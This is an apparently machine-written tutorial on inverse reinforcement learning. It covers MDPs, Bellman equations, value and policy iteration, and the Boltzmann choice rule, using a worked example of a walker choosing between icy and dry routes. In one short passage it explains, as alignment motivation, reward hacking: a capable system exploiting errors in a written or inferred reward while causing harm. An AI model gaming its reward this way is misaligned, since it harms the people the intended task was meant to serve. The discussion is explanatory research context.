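# Inverse reinforcement learning from human behaviour: from dynamics and reward to predicted actions, and back

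## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and the parts it uses

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. An observer records a person's choices, assumes the person was trying to obtain some reward, and searches for a reward that would explain the choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the output as a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a designer supplies the reward and a program learns, mostly by trial and error, how to collect as much of it as it can. IRL reverses this by starting from the behaviour and solving for the reward. Reward here means a numerical score for anything a person might like or dislike. Economists call it utility,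 and control engineers use its negative, which they call cost or loss.

Different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so an observer cannot infer a person's reward from behaviour alone. Someone who takes the long way home, for example, may enjoy the walk or may be avoiding something on the short way. To narrow down the reward, the observer also needs a model of the person's surroundings and of how the person decides.

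### A walker at a junction

A walker stands at a junction with two ways home. The short path takes one step but is icy, with a 0.2 chance of a fall. The long road is dry and takes three steps. Each step has a reward of −1, and a fall adds −θ, where θ measures how bad a fall is for this walker and is unknown to the observer. Rewards are not discounted over time, and the walk ends after either route, whether or not the walker falls. The observer sees the walker choose the long road three times and the short path once, and must estimate θ from these four choices.

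The observer treats everything except θ as known and assumes that the walker knows the risk on the ice. The walker did not take the same route all four times, so a model in which people always take the better route can produce these choices only if the two routes are exactly equally good.

### The parts of the model

IRL usually describes a situation like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by its set of states S, set of actions A, dynamics model T, reward function R and discount factor γ.

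A state s is a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next. An action a is something the person can do there. The dynamics model gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state and the action taken:

T(s′ | s, a)

"Markov" means that the formula doesn't depend on how the person arrived at s. If the three steps of the road count as a single action, the dynamics model for the walker has only three numbers. The short path leads to a fall with probability 0.2 and to a safe arrival with probability 0.8, and the long road leads to a safe arrival with probability 1.

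The reward function attaches a number to what happens. Authors variously let it depend on the state, on the state and action, or on the next state as well. A common form is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of an outcome such as a car's speed or its distance from the car ahead:

R_θ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_kφ_k(s, a)

The φs are the features, which the observer picks in advance. The θs are the reward parameters, which measure how much the person likes or dislikes each feature, and the observer uses IRL to infer them. The walker has two features, steps and falls. The weight on a step is −1 and the weight on a fall is −θ, so a larger θ means the walker dislikes falling more. Fixing the weight on a step at −1 sets the unit, so θ = 5 would mean the walker minds a fall as much as five steps.

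The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. In problems that never end, a γ below 1 keeps the total finite. The walk home ends at once, and γ = 1 does no harm there. (Economists often write β for the discount factor, as do Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning traditions together. In work on IRL, β more often means the rationality coefficient, which comes in below.)

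A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It describes behaviour completely but does not specify the motive behind it.

Wants and behaviour meet in the Q-value. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward that the person can expect from taking that action now and then continuing as planned:

Q_θ(s, a) = E[ R_θ(s₀, a₀) + γR_θ(s₁, a₁) + γ²R_θ(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

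E is the average over possible random outcomes, with each next state drawn from T. The later actions a₁, a₂ and so on come from the planner, the procedure that turns a dynamics model and reward parameters into Q-values. With an optimal planner, each later action is the best one available. Other planners, such as one that looks only a few steps ahead, give different Q-values from the same reward parameters.

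What remains is the step from Q-values to actions. A choice rule is a formula for that step, and the usual one in IRL is the Boltzmann rule, also called softmax:

P(a | s; θ) ∝ exp(β Q_θ(s, a))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the exponential for each action and scales the results to add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely choices follow the Q-values. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at very large β the person almost always takes the best action. In between, better actions are more likely but worse ones still happen, so the rule allows for the walker's single trip over the ice. Applying the choice rule in every state gives a predicted policy.

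### The diagram, and the problem run backwards

Dragan's 2019 slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, show these parts in a flow chart that has become a standard picture of the subject. The reward parameters θ and a dynamics model μ go into a box labelled "Optimal Planner", which outputs a Q-function, the Q-values of all actions in all states. The Q-function and the person's current state together give the probability of each action. Dragan writes x for the state and u for the action, following control engineering, and leaves β out of this chart, which amounts to setting it to 1.

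The chart is useful partly because it separates assumptions that are easy to conflate. Later in the slides, Dragan puts a question mark beside the dynamics model, notes that people "don't necessarily know the true dynamics", and replaces μ with a second unknown, η, for the dynamics the person believes in. The rest of the chart can stay the same, and an observer could doubt the planner in the same way. The dynamics model, the planner and the choice rule together make up the human model, which is the observer's account of how this person gets from wants to actions.

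Read from left to right, the chart predicts behaviour. IRL reads it from right to left. The observer has the demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions:

D = {(s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …}

The observer also has a human model, and looks for the θ under which the recorded actions were likely. Arora and Doshi state the problem formally and a little more generally. They start from an MDP with the reward removed and a set of demonstrations recorded without error, and ask for the reward that "best explains" the behaviour. IRL methods differ in how they define "best". Given a choice rule, the natural definition is statistical, so a good θ is one that makes the observed actions probable.

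Inferring θ from behaviour is harder than predicting behaviour from θ. Given θ and a human model, one can calculate the predicted action probabilities. But several values of θ may fit the same demonstrations, and if the reward function is flexible enough, many always will. Even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour

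A more direct way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy directly to the recorded pairs of states and actions. It doesn't need a planner or the assumption that the person wants anything. IRL needs both, and either can be wrong.

Inferring the reward mainly lets an observer keep predicting behaviour after the world changes. If the town grits the icy path and the chance of a fall drops to 0.02, a copied policy still sends the walker down the long road three times in four, because it contains only the old action probabilities. An observer with an estimate of θ can put the new probability into the dynamics model and run the planner again. Arora and Doshi credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a learned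 policy useless, while the reward still applies. Andrew Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase Jordan Alexander quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an adversarial imitation method failed completely. When the researchers instead inferred a reward with a method designed to separate it from the dynamics, and trained the ant on that reward with its new body, it learned to crawl. The method's design mattered because two rewards can predict the same behaviour in the original environment but different behaviour in a new one, so a reward that fits the demonstrations well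 may not transfer.

Economists have long wanted the same thing, but to predict how people will respond to policies that no government has tried. Denmark has for decades taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over time, so there is no record of how Danes behave under a low tax for a model to copy. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated drivers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded under the existing tax, then computed what the same drivers would do under other rates. In the model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions are only as good as the model's account of car owners. Rawat and Rust note that simpler models that only summarise behaviour can also make some such predictions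 where past policies have varied enough.

Ng and Russell also claim that a reward describes a task more succinctly than a policy does. A policy for |S| states with |A| actions each has |S| × (|A| − 1) free parameters, and the observer needs data bearing on all of them. A reward may need only a handful. In slides on robots that work around people, Dragan argues for learning only the reward parameters θ rather than the whole map from states to human actions, because people have intentions and a learner should build that in. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application in which researchers captured an expert helicopter pilot's preferences with 24 features and used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Rewards can also be large. Google Maps has fitted a route-choice reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, the largest published use of IRL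 that Rawat and Rust know of. They report a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in global route quality. At that size, the reason to use IRL is that the reward can be used to plan new routes, and compactness matters little.

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually intend, took up IRL because rewards are hard to write down. Alexander's example is driving. A designer would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide exactly how much more important a pedestrian is than a stop sign. If the list is wrong, a capable system may score well on it and still do harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) compares such failures, known as reward hacking, to universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. It presents learning an approximation of the true reward as one response. IRL can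 learn such an approximation from ordinary behaviour, and Russell has suggested that machines might learn human values by observing people. But the approximation is only as good as the model of the human used to infer it, and a system that optimises an inferred reward can exploit its errors just as it would exploit errors in a reward written by a designer.

### Origins

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse question for control systems by asking for every performance index under which a given control law, a fixed rule for steering a machine, is optimal. Kalman solved the problem for linear dynamics, a linear control law, quadratic losses and a single control variable. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, asked the same question about human operators. Engineers often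 said that a trained operator behaves optimally, and Obermayer and Muckler wanted to know by what criterion. They took existing mathematical models of human operators and computed the weights that would make each one optimal. The data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea of an optimising operator. They also saw that the question is trivial without restrictions, because any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss function.

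In the 1980s economists developed a similar method, called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) lists the founding papers: Wolpin (1984) on fertility and child mortality, Miller (1984) on occupations, Pakes (1986) on patent renewal and Rust (1987) on the replacement of bus engines. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust used this concrete case to try out a way of estimating a forward-looking person's preferences from a record of their choices. Machine-learning researchers later derived nearly the same model independently.

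Russell posed the problem to that field in a short 1998 paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. The task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its physical environment. One use Russell had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, where nobody can simply write down the reward. Two years later, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. Two require the whole policy, and the third uses only a finite set of recorded trajectories. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, so their formulation does not allow for a walker who is merely inconsistent. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir introduced the softmax choice rule to IRL in 2007, twenty years after Rust had used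 the same formula for Zurcher's engines.

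## Computing Q-values from a dynamics model and reward parameters

To test a guess at θ, the observer has to work out how good each action would be for someone with that θ. This calculation is standard, and a computer can do it exactly for any MDP of moderate size, but writing down the MDP takes more judgement.

### What counts as a state

The state has to include everything that affects what happens next and everything the person cares about, so position alone is often not enough. Someone who wants to post a letter on the way home values passing the postbox only until the letter is posted, so the observer has to add "letter posted" to the state. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer rewards that depend on history. They add the history to the demonstrations and search for a reward machine, a small memory that tracks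 what has already happened and sets the reward accordingly. Habits cause a similar problem, because an animal's next movement often depends on its last one. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) notes that such behaviour fits the reinforcement-learning framework only if the state includes previous actions.

Each quantity added to the state multiplies the number of possible states. If the observer divides each of d continuous quantities into N levels, there are Nᵈ states. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes each moment of a simulated road crossing with 113 numbers. Ten levels for each would give 10¹¹³ states, which is too many to list, so the planner has to be approximate.

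Road networks are easier. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) treats each road segment as a state and each permitted turn as an action, which gives about 200 million states. The destination is a zero-reward state that the traveller never leaves. Each destination therefore defines a slightly different MDP, but they all share one reward function for roads.

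### Information the person had and the record lacks

Sometimes the observer has no record of a variable they would want to include in the state. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset lacks blood pressure, patients with identical records receive different treatments. Ordinary IRL might then infer that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors' decisions were mistakes, when all of them were right.

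Nobody can reconstruct the missing readings from the choices alone. Benac and colleagues instead estimate how much must be missing if the doctors acted almost optimally. They first fit one shared reward, r̄_θ, to the recorded data. Then they freeze it and give each episode n, such as one patient's stay in hospital, its own adjustment:

r(z_n, x, a) = r̄_θ(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) z_{n,k,a}

Here x is the recorded part of the state. Each κ is a bump centred on a point μ_k, equal to 1 at the centre and close to 0 far away, so the coefficient z_{n,k,a} raises or lowers the reward of action a only near μ_k. The fitting procedure favours a match with the observed actions and penalises large coefficients. A further penalty keeps the Q-values roughly consistent with the rewards, because otherwise the procedure could choose Q-values that just copy the observed actions. The average total size of an episode's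 coefficients measures the missing information.

Benac and colleagues tried this on simulated navigation, where hidden instructions determined which way to turn, and on a cancer simulator with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. They also used records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians chose no treatment, a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, or both the drug and fluid. The researchers hid some features in the cancer and intensive-care data.

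| What the observer could see | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: position, one hidden instruction | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation: position, one instruction governing two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation: position, two independent instructions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer: all features but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
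| Cancer: time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

(The navigation percentages cover only the places where the hidden instruction mattered.)

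The size of the adjustment behaves as a measure of missing information should. One instruction that governs two turns needs about the same adjustment as one that governs a single turn, and two independent instructions need more than twice as much. In the intensive-care data, adding features that carry little information about treatment hardly changed the size.

The jump in matched actions is weaker evidence, because a model with this many coefficients should fit well even though the penalty keeps most of them small. Each intensive-care stay has 120 coefficients (30 bumps times four actions) but only about 60 hourly records. The method also can't show that the doctors were right. An adjustment of 5.63 remains even with every recorded feature included, and it could reflect things clinicians saw at the bedside or disagreement between them. Benac and colleagues assume from the start that the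 doctors are experts, and an observer who trusted the record more than the doctors would interpret the same adjustment as the doctors' error.

### What the reward depends on

A linear reward on named features is the easiest kind to interpret, since each weight is the value of one more unit of its feature. For a fixed policy, the Q-value is just the sum of each weight times the expected discounted total of its feature. The walker's short path has one expected step and 0.2 expected falls, so only the weights on those two numbers remain to be found. But a linear reward leaves out anything the observer didn't list. A neural network can learn combinations of measurements that nobody specified, though its individual weights mean nothing on their own.

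Barnes and colleagues compared several forms of reward on the same trips in nine metropolitan areas. At world scale, their linear reward has 3,900 parameters, their neural network has 144,000, and a reward with a separate parameter for every link in the road network has 360 million. With their best planner, the linear reward predicted 45.5 per cent of driving routes exactly, the neural network 46.3 per cent and the link-by-link reward 49.3 per cent. Adding the neural network and link-by-link rewards together gave 50.3 per cent. A baseline with hand-tuned penalties predicted 42.7 per cent.

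The neural network alone gained less than a percentage point over the linear reward, and most of the improvement came from fitting individual links. Some of those link parameters don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the fitted model put a large positive reward on the gated stretch to cancel the error. This helps with directions, but it would be wrong to read the reward as a preference for driving through the gate. The link-by-link reward on its own was also badly overconfident. It predicted more routes exactly than the linear reward did, but on average it gave a far lower probability to the routes people took.

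The observer must also decide whether the reward depends on states alone or on actions too. A state-only reward has |S| values to estimate instead of |S| × |A|, and it suits goals such as being at home. But the effort and money a person spends usually depend on the action. Rawat and Rust describe a model in which readers of serialised fiction weigh the cost of opening the next episode against the value of continuing the story. Two readers at the same point in the story pay different amounts if one reads on and the other stops, and a state-only reward cannot represent that difference.

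With action rewards, it is easy to mix up wants and facts. A fall is an outcome, so the reward for stepping onto the ice is an average over two outcomes:

R_θ(junction, short) = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1 − θ) = −1 − 0.2θ

At θ = 10 this comes to −3. An observer who stored only the −3 would have combined the chance of a fall with the reward, and would keep using that number to predict behaviour even after the town gritted the path and made a fall less likely.

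### Dynamics, discount and horizon

For a road map, the dynamics are known because a given turn always leads to the same road. In other settings, the observer can estimate them by counting how often each next state followed each state and action. For example, 20 falls in 100 walks over the ice would give the walker's 0.2 probability of falling. Counting works badly for actions that people avoid, and those may be the actions that would reveal what they dislike. Observers then usually assume that the person believes the same probabilities, though people can be wrong about their surroundings. Economists call this assumption rational expectations.

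The observer can also skip the dynamics model and use recorded transitions, each a state, an action and the next state, as samples of the dynamics. Benac and colleagues did this for intensive care, where they had no model of how patients respond. According to Rawat and Rust, Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) found that when the form of the dynamics is known, their estimator of this kind uses data less efficiently than methods that rely on a dynamics model. As the model becomes richer, those methods deteriorate and can end up worse than the estimator. Without an explicit model, though, the observer has no probability of falling to adjust when the town grits the path, and must find new transitions.

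The remaining choice is how far ahead the person looks. Most studies assume a discount factor, though Barnes and colleagues, whose trips all end at a destination, don't discount. A planning horizon of h steps ignores all rewards after step h, rather than shrinking them gradually as a discount factor does.

The true discount factor isn't always the best one to use. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated optimal experts with γ₀ = 0.99 on four grid tasks. They tried 20 smaller values, fitted a reward with each on 80 per cent of the demonstrations, and kept the value that best predicted the expert's actions in the other 20 per cent. On every task a discount factor below 0.99 worked best. They explain this with a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than the expert's, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

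loss ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ̂)²] × √[(1/2N) ln(|S||Π_γ̂| / δ)] + [(γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))] × R_max

N is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, R_max the largest possible reward, γ̂ the discount factor used in fitting, and Π_γ̂ the set of policies that are optimal at γ̂ for some reward. The first term is the risk of overfitting, which grows with γ̂ and falls with more data. The second is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, which is zero when γ̂ = γ₀.

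Part of the explanation is that a small γ̂ can leave fewer policies to choose from when rewards depend only on states. This doesn't hold for arbitrary rewards on state-action pairs, because even γ̂ = 0 can reproduce any deterministic policy if the observer gives each chosen action the highest reward. The simulations are therefore better support than the theorem. But they measured only whether the learned policy picked the expert's actions, so a low γ̂ that predicts a person well doesn't show that the person is short-sighted.

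Kim and colleagues studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their planner mixes several depths of lookahead, with weights that depend on the current state. On held-out episodes, its most likely action matched the pedestrian's 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.9 per cent for a standard method with unlimited lookahead. For drivers, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 per cent. A single fixed depth reached 61.0 per cent for pedestrians and 65.4 per cent for drivers, so the gain for pedestrians seems to come mostly from limiting the depth at all, and the gain for drivers mostly from letting it vary. Behavioural cloning was more accurate than all of these, at 68.9 per cent for pedestrians and 79.4 per cent for drivers. On the highway, the estimated change in depth near other cars also varied a great deal between training runs, so it is hard to treat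 as a fact about the driver.

### The Bellman equation

Once these choices are made, the Q-values follow from one equation. Separate the first reward from the sum that defines a Q-value and take a factor of γ out of the rest:

Q(s, a) = R_θ(s, a) + γ E[ R_θ(s₁, a₁) + γR_θ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expression in brackets is the total reward from the next state onwards. Suppose the person will act optimally from there. Because the problem is Markov, the best way to continue depends only on s₁, so the expected total from s₁ is the Q-value of the best action in s₁. Averaging over the possible next states gives the Bellman optimality equation:

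Q*(s, a) = R_θ(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′)

The star marks optimal values. The largest Q-value in a state is the value of that state, V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a).

The walker's problem has an end and no loops, so the observer can solve it backwards from home. Split the long road into its three steps, which puts two states between the junction and home. Being home is worth 0, since the walk is over. One step from home the value is −1 + 0 = −1, and two steps away it is −1 + (−1) = −2. At the junction, then:

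Q(long) = −1 + (−2) = −3

Q(short) = −1 − 0.2θ

The short path saves two steps but adds 0.2 expected falls, so its advantage is Q(short) − Q(long) = 2 − 0.2θ. At θ = 10, the walker is indifferent between the paths. If θ is below 10, the walker should take the short path across the ice.

### Value iteration and policy iteration

Most problems have loops. A driver can circle the block, so the value of each street depends on the value of the next one all the way round, and there is no last street to start from. Value iteration deals with this by starting from any guess, such as V₀ = 0 everywhere, and updating every state again and again:

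V_{k+1}(s) = max_a [ R_θ(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′) ]

For the walker with θ = 15, the first sweep through the states gives the long road a Q-value of −1, because the initial guess assigns zero value to everything beyond the next step. The second sweep gives −2 and the third −3, after which the values stop changing. The short path has a Q-value of −4 from the first sweep because it ends after one step. The first two sweeps overestimate the long road, and in other problems stopping early can rank the wrong action highest.

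Value iteration converges because each sweep shrinks the error. Suppose two guesses, V and W, differ by at most d in any state. Swapping one for the other changes the average over next states by at most d, and the discount reduces that to γd. Taking the best action can't enlarge the difference, because the maximum of several numbers never changes by more than the number that changed most. After one sweep, the guesses therefore differ by at most γd. An update that shrinks differences this way is called a contraction. If W is the true V*, which a sweep leaves unchanged, the error in V after k sweeps is at most γᵏ times its initial value.

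The error shrinks much more slowly when γ is close to 1. Cutting the error bound by a factor of 1,000 takes 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99. The values can also be far from correct even when a sweep barely changes them. The error before a sweep can be as large as the change that sweep makes divided by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 a change of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 1. An error that is the same in every state does no harm, because it leaves the differences between actions unchanged. At γ = 1 the contraction argument fails, and the walker's values converge only because every route ends.

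Each sweep takes on the order of |A||S|² arithmetic operations, because it averages over all possible next states for every action in every state. With 1,000 states and five actions, that is about five million operations. When each action can lead to only a few states, the observer can skip the next states that have zero probability. In a road network with 200 million segments, |S|² would be 4 × 10¹⁶, but a driver at the end of a segment typically has fewer than ten next segments to choose from.

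Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, improves a complete policy instead of a set of values. Start with any policy δ that names one action for each state. The value of following it for ever satisfies V_δ = r_δ + γT_δV_δ, where r_δ lists the rewards of the chosen actions and T_δ their transition probabilities. This is a set of |S| linear equations with an exact solution:

V_δ = (I − γT_δ)⁻¹ r_δ

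The procedure then switches each state to the action that looks best given V_δ, and repeats both steps until no action changes. For the walker with θ = 15, suppose the initial policy always takes the short path, which is worth −4 at the junction. The long road would give −1 + (−2) = −3, so the policy switches to it. After a second evaluation, no action changes. In general, no switch lowers the value of any state, and the number of policies is finite, so the procedure must stop, and it stops at an optimal policy.

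Solving the linear equations takes on the order of |S|³ operations, or about a billion for 1,000 states. That is about as many as 200 sweeps of value iteration in the example with five actions. Policy iteration usually needs only a few rounds, so by these rough counts it takes more computation than value iteration at γ = 0.9 and becomes competitive at γ = 0.99.

There are guarantees for bad cases too, but they depend on the discount factor. With n states and m actions in each, *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration* gives a limit on the number of rounds proportional to

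[nm / (1 − γ)] × log(1 / (1 − γ))

This limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that when γ may be arbitrarily close to 1, Howard's method needs exponentially many rounds on some problems, even if the dynamics are deterministic. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) obtains faster running times for other exact methods by combining policy evaluation with approximately optimal values.

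IRL requires a new set of Q-values for each θ, because changing θ changes the rewards. A search may try thousands of values of θ, so large applications rely on approximate planning.

### How the inputs move the walker's Q-values

If the chance of falling on the ice is p, the short path is worth −1 − pθ. The long road is worth −3 regardless of p, so the short path's advantage over it is 2 − pθ.

| Fall chance p | θ | Q(short) | Q(long) | Advantage of the short path |
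|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 10 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 15 | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| 0.02 | 15 | −1.3 | −3 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 5 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Gritting the path moves the point of indifference from θ = 10 to θ = 100, so the walker with θ = 15 should now take the short path. The last row has the same Q-values as the second because they depend on p and θ only through their product. A walker who minds falls half as much but faces twice the risk behaves identically, so an observer who assumes the wrong chance of falling will infer the wrong θ and still fit the walker's choices equally well.

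With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the long road is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and the point of indifference drops to θ = 8.55. A walker who looks only one step ahead would value the long road at −1 and the short path at −1 − 0.2θ, and would choose the short path only if θ were negative, meaning that falling was rewarding. If such a walker does take the short path once, an observer who has assumed the one-step horizon must either treat the choice as a mistake or infer a negative θ.

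### Why an optimal planner alone predicts badly

With these Q-values, an exactly optimal planner takes the short path with probability 1 when θ is below 10 and the long road with probability 1 when θ is above 10. Since the walker took both routes, every θ except 10 gives at least one of the four trips, and therefore the whole record, a probability of zero. At θ = 10 both routes are optimal, so any mixture is allowed and the planner doesn't predict how often each should occur.

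More data doesn't help. If the walker had taken the long road 999 times and the short path once, the answer would still be θ = 10, although such a walker surely minds falling more than one who takes the short path every fourth time. Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy.

Economists deal with it by assuming that the person saw something the observer didn't. Suppose that on the day of the short trip the town had gritted the path, cutting the chance of a fall to 0.02. Staying off the ice on the other three days requires θ of at least 10, and using the gritted path requires θ of at most 100, so any value in between explains all four choices without any mistakes. But the observer seldom knows what was different on a particular day and has to treat the difference as random. Others attribute the randomness to the person, who sometimes picks a worse action. Some planners also account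 for this randomness when valuing later states, using the soft Bellman equation.

Under either account, the size of the advantage matters as well as its sign. At θ = 11 the short path is worse by only 0.2, a fifth of a step, so a walker might easily take it now and then. At θ = 50 it is worse by 8. The optimal planner gives the short path a probability of zero in both cases.

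## Turning Q-values into predicted action probabilities

The Boltzmann rule does take the size of the advantage into account. Written out in full, it is

P(a | s; θ) = exp(βQ_θ(s, a)) / Σ_{a′} exp(βQ_θ(s, a′))

With two actions, only the gap between their Q-values matters. For the walker that gap is 2 − 0.2θ, so

P(short) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2 − 0.2θ)))

At β = 1, the walker takes the short path with probability 0.73 if θ = 5 and 0.27 if θ = 15. Other values of β give different predictions from the same Q-values:

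| β | P(short) at θ = 5 | P(short) at θ = 11 | P(short) at θ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

At θ = 11, even a walker with β = 10 takes the slightly worse short path about one time in eight. Increasing an action's advantage by 1/β multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7. The value of β can therefore be interpreted only once the observer has fixed the scale of the reward.

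Economists and machine-learning researchers have justified this convenient rule by deriving it from different assumptions about where the randomness comes from.

### Tastes the observer can't see

In the economists' model, the walker never makes a mistake. On each trip, every action a has an extra reward ε(a) that the walker knows and the observer doesn't. For example, the walker might have new boots or want to pass the bakery. The walker always picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a), so the choices look random only to the observer. Rawat and Rust trace the approach to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in a study of bus engines.

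The predicted probabilities depend on how ε varies. The usual assumption is that each ε(a) is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Apart from a constant that sets the average to zero, the probability that ε falls below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). The chance that action a has a total reward near x while every other total is lower is then proportional to

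exp(βQ(s, a)) × exp(−βx) × exp(−exp(−βx) Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)))

Only the first factor depends on a, so summing over all x gives choice probabilities proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), which is the Boltzmann rule.

Here a larger β means that the reward hidden from the observer varies less. The hidden reward of each route has a standard deviation of about 1.3 steps at β = 1 and about 0.13 steps at β = 10.

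Rawat and Rust say that the Gumbel shape is restrictive but has the great advantage of making computation easy. Normally distributed tastes, for example, give no comparably simple formula for the action probabilities. They say much the same about the assumption that hidden tastes on one occasion don't carry over to the next. If a walker with a sprained ankle avoided the ice for a month, the model would treat each of those trips as independent evidence about θ.

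### The most random choice that fits

The other derivation starts from how little the observer knows. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best Q-value by some average amount. Many sets of action probabilities fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most unpredictable of them, the one with the highest entropy:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

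We find it by maximising H(π) + β Σ_a π(a)Q(a) + λ Σ_a π(a), where the multiplier β enforces the average shortfall and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives −log π(a) − 1 + βQ(a) + λ = 0, so π(a) is again proportional to exp(βQ(a)).

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this argument to connect the rule to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. For the walker at θ = 5, the long road is worse by 1, so the average shortfall equals the probability of taking it. A shortfall of 0.27 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of 0.5 gives β = 0. A shortfall above 0.5 gives a negative β, which describes a person who favours the worse option.

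The β that corresponds to a given shortfall depends on the decision. At θ = 50, where the ice is worse by 8, a shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 0.42 instead of 1. An observer who uses the same β for every decision therefore also assumes something about how a person's shortfall varies with the stakes.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the argument to sequences of actions. It requires the policy to match the demonstrations' average feature totals instead of their average reward. For the walker, this means the same average number of steps and falls per trip. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, the policy also earns the same average reward as the person, whatever the weights are. The method picks the most random policy that meets this constraint, and the multipliers on the features act as reward weights.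 These weights absorb β, so it does not appear separately. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to long-run averages of features.

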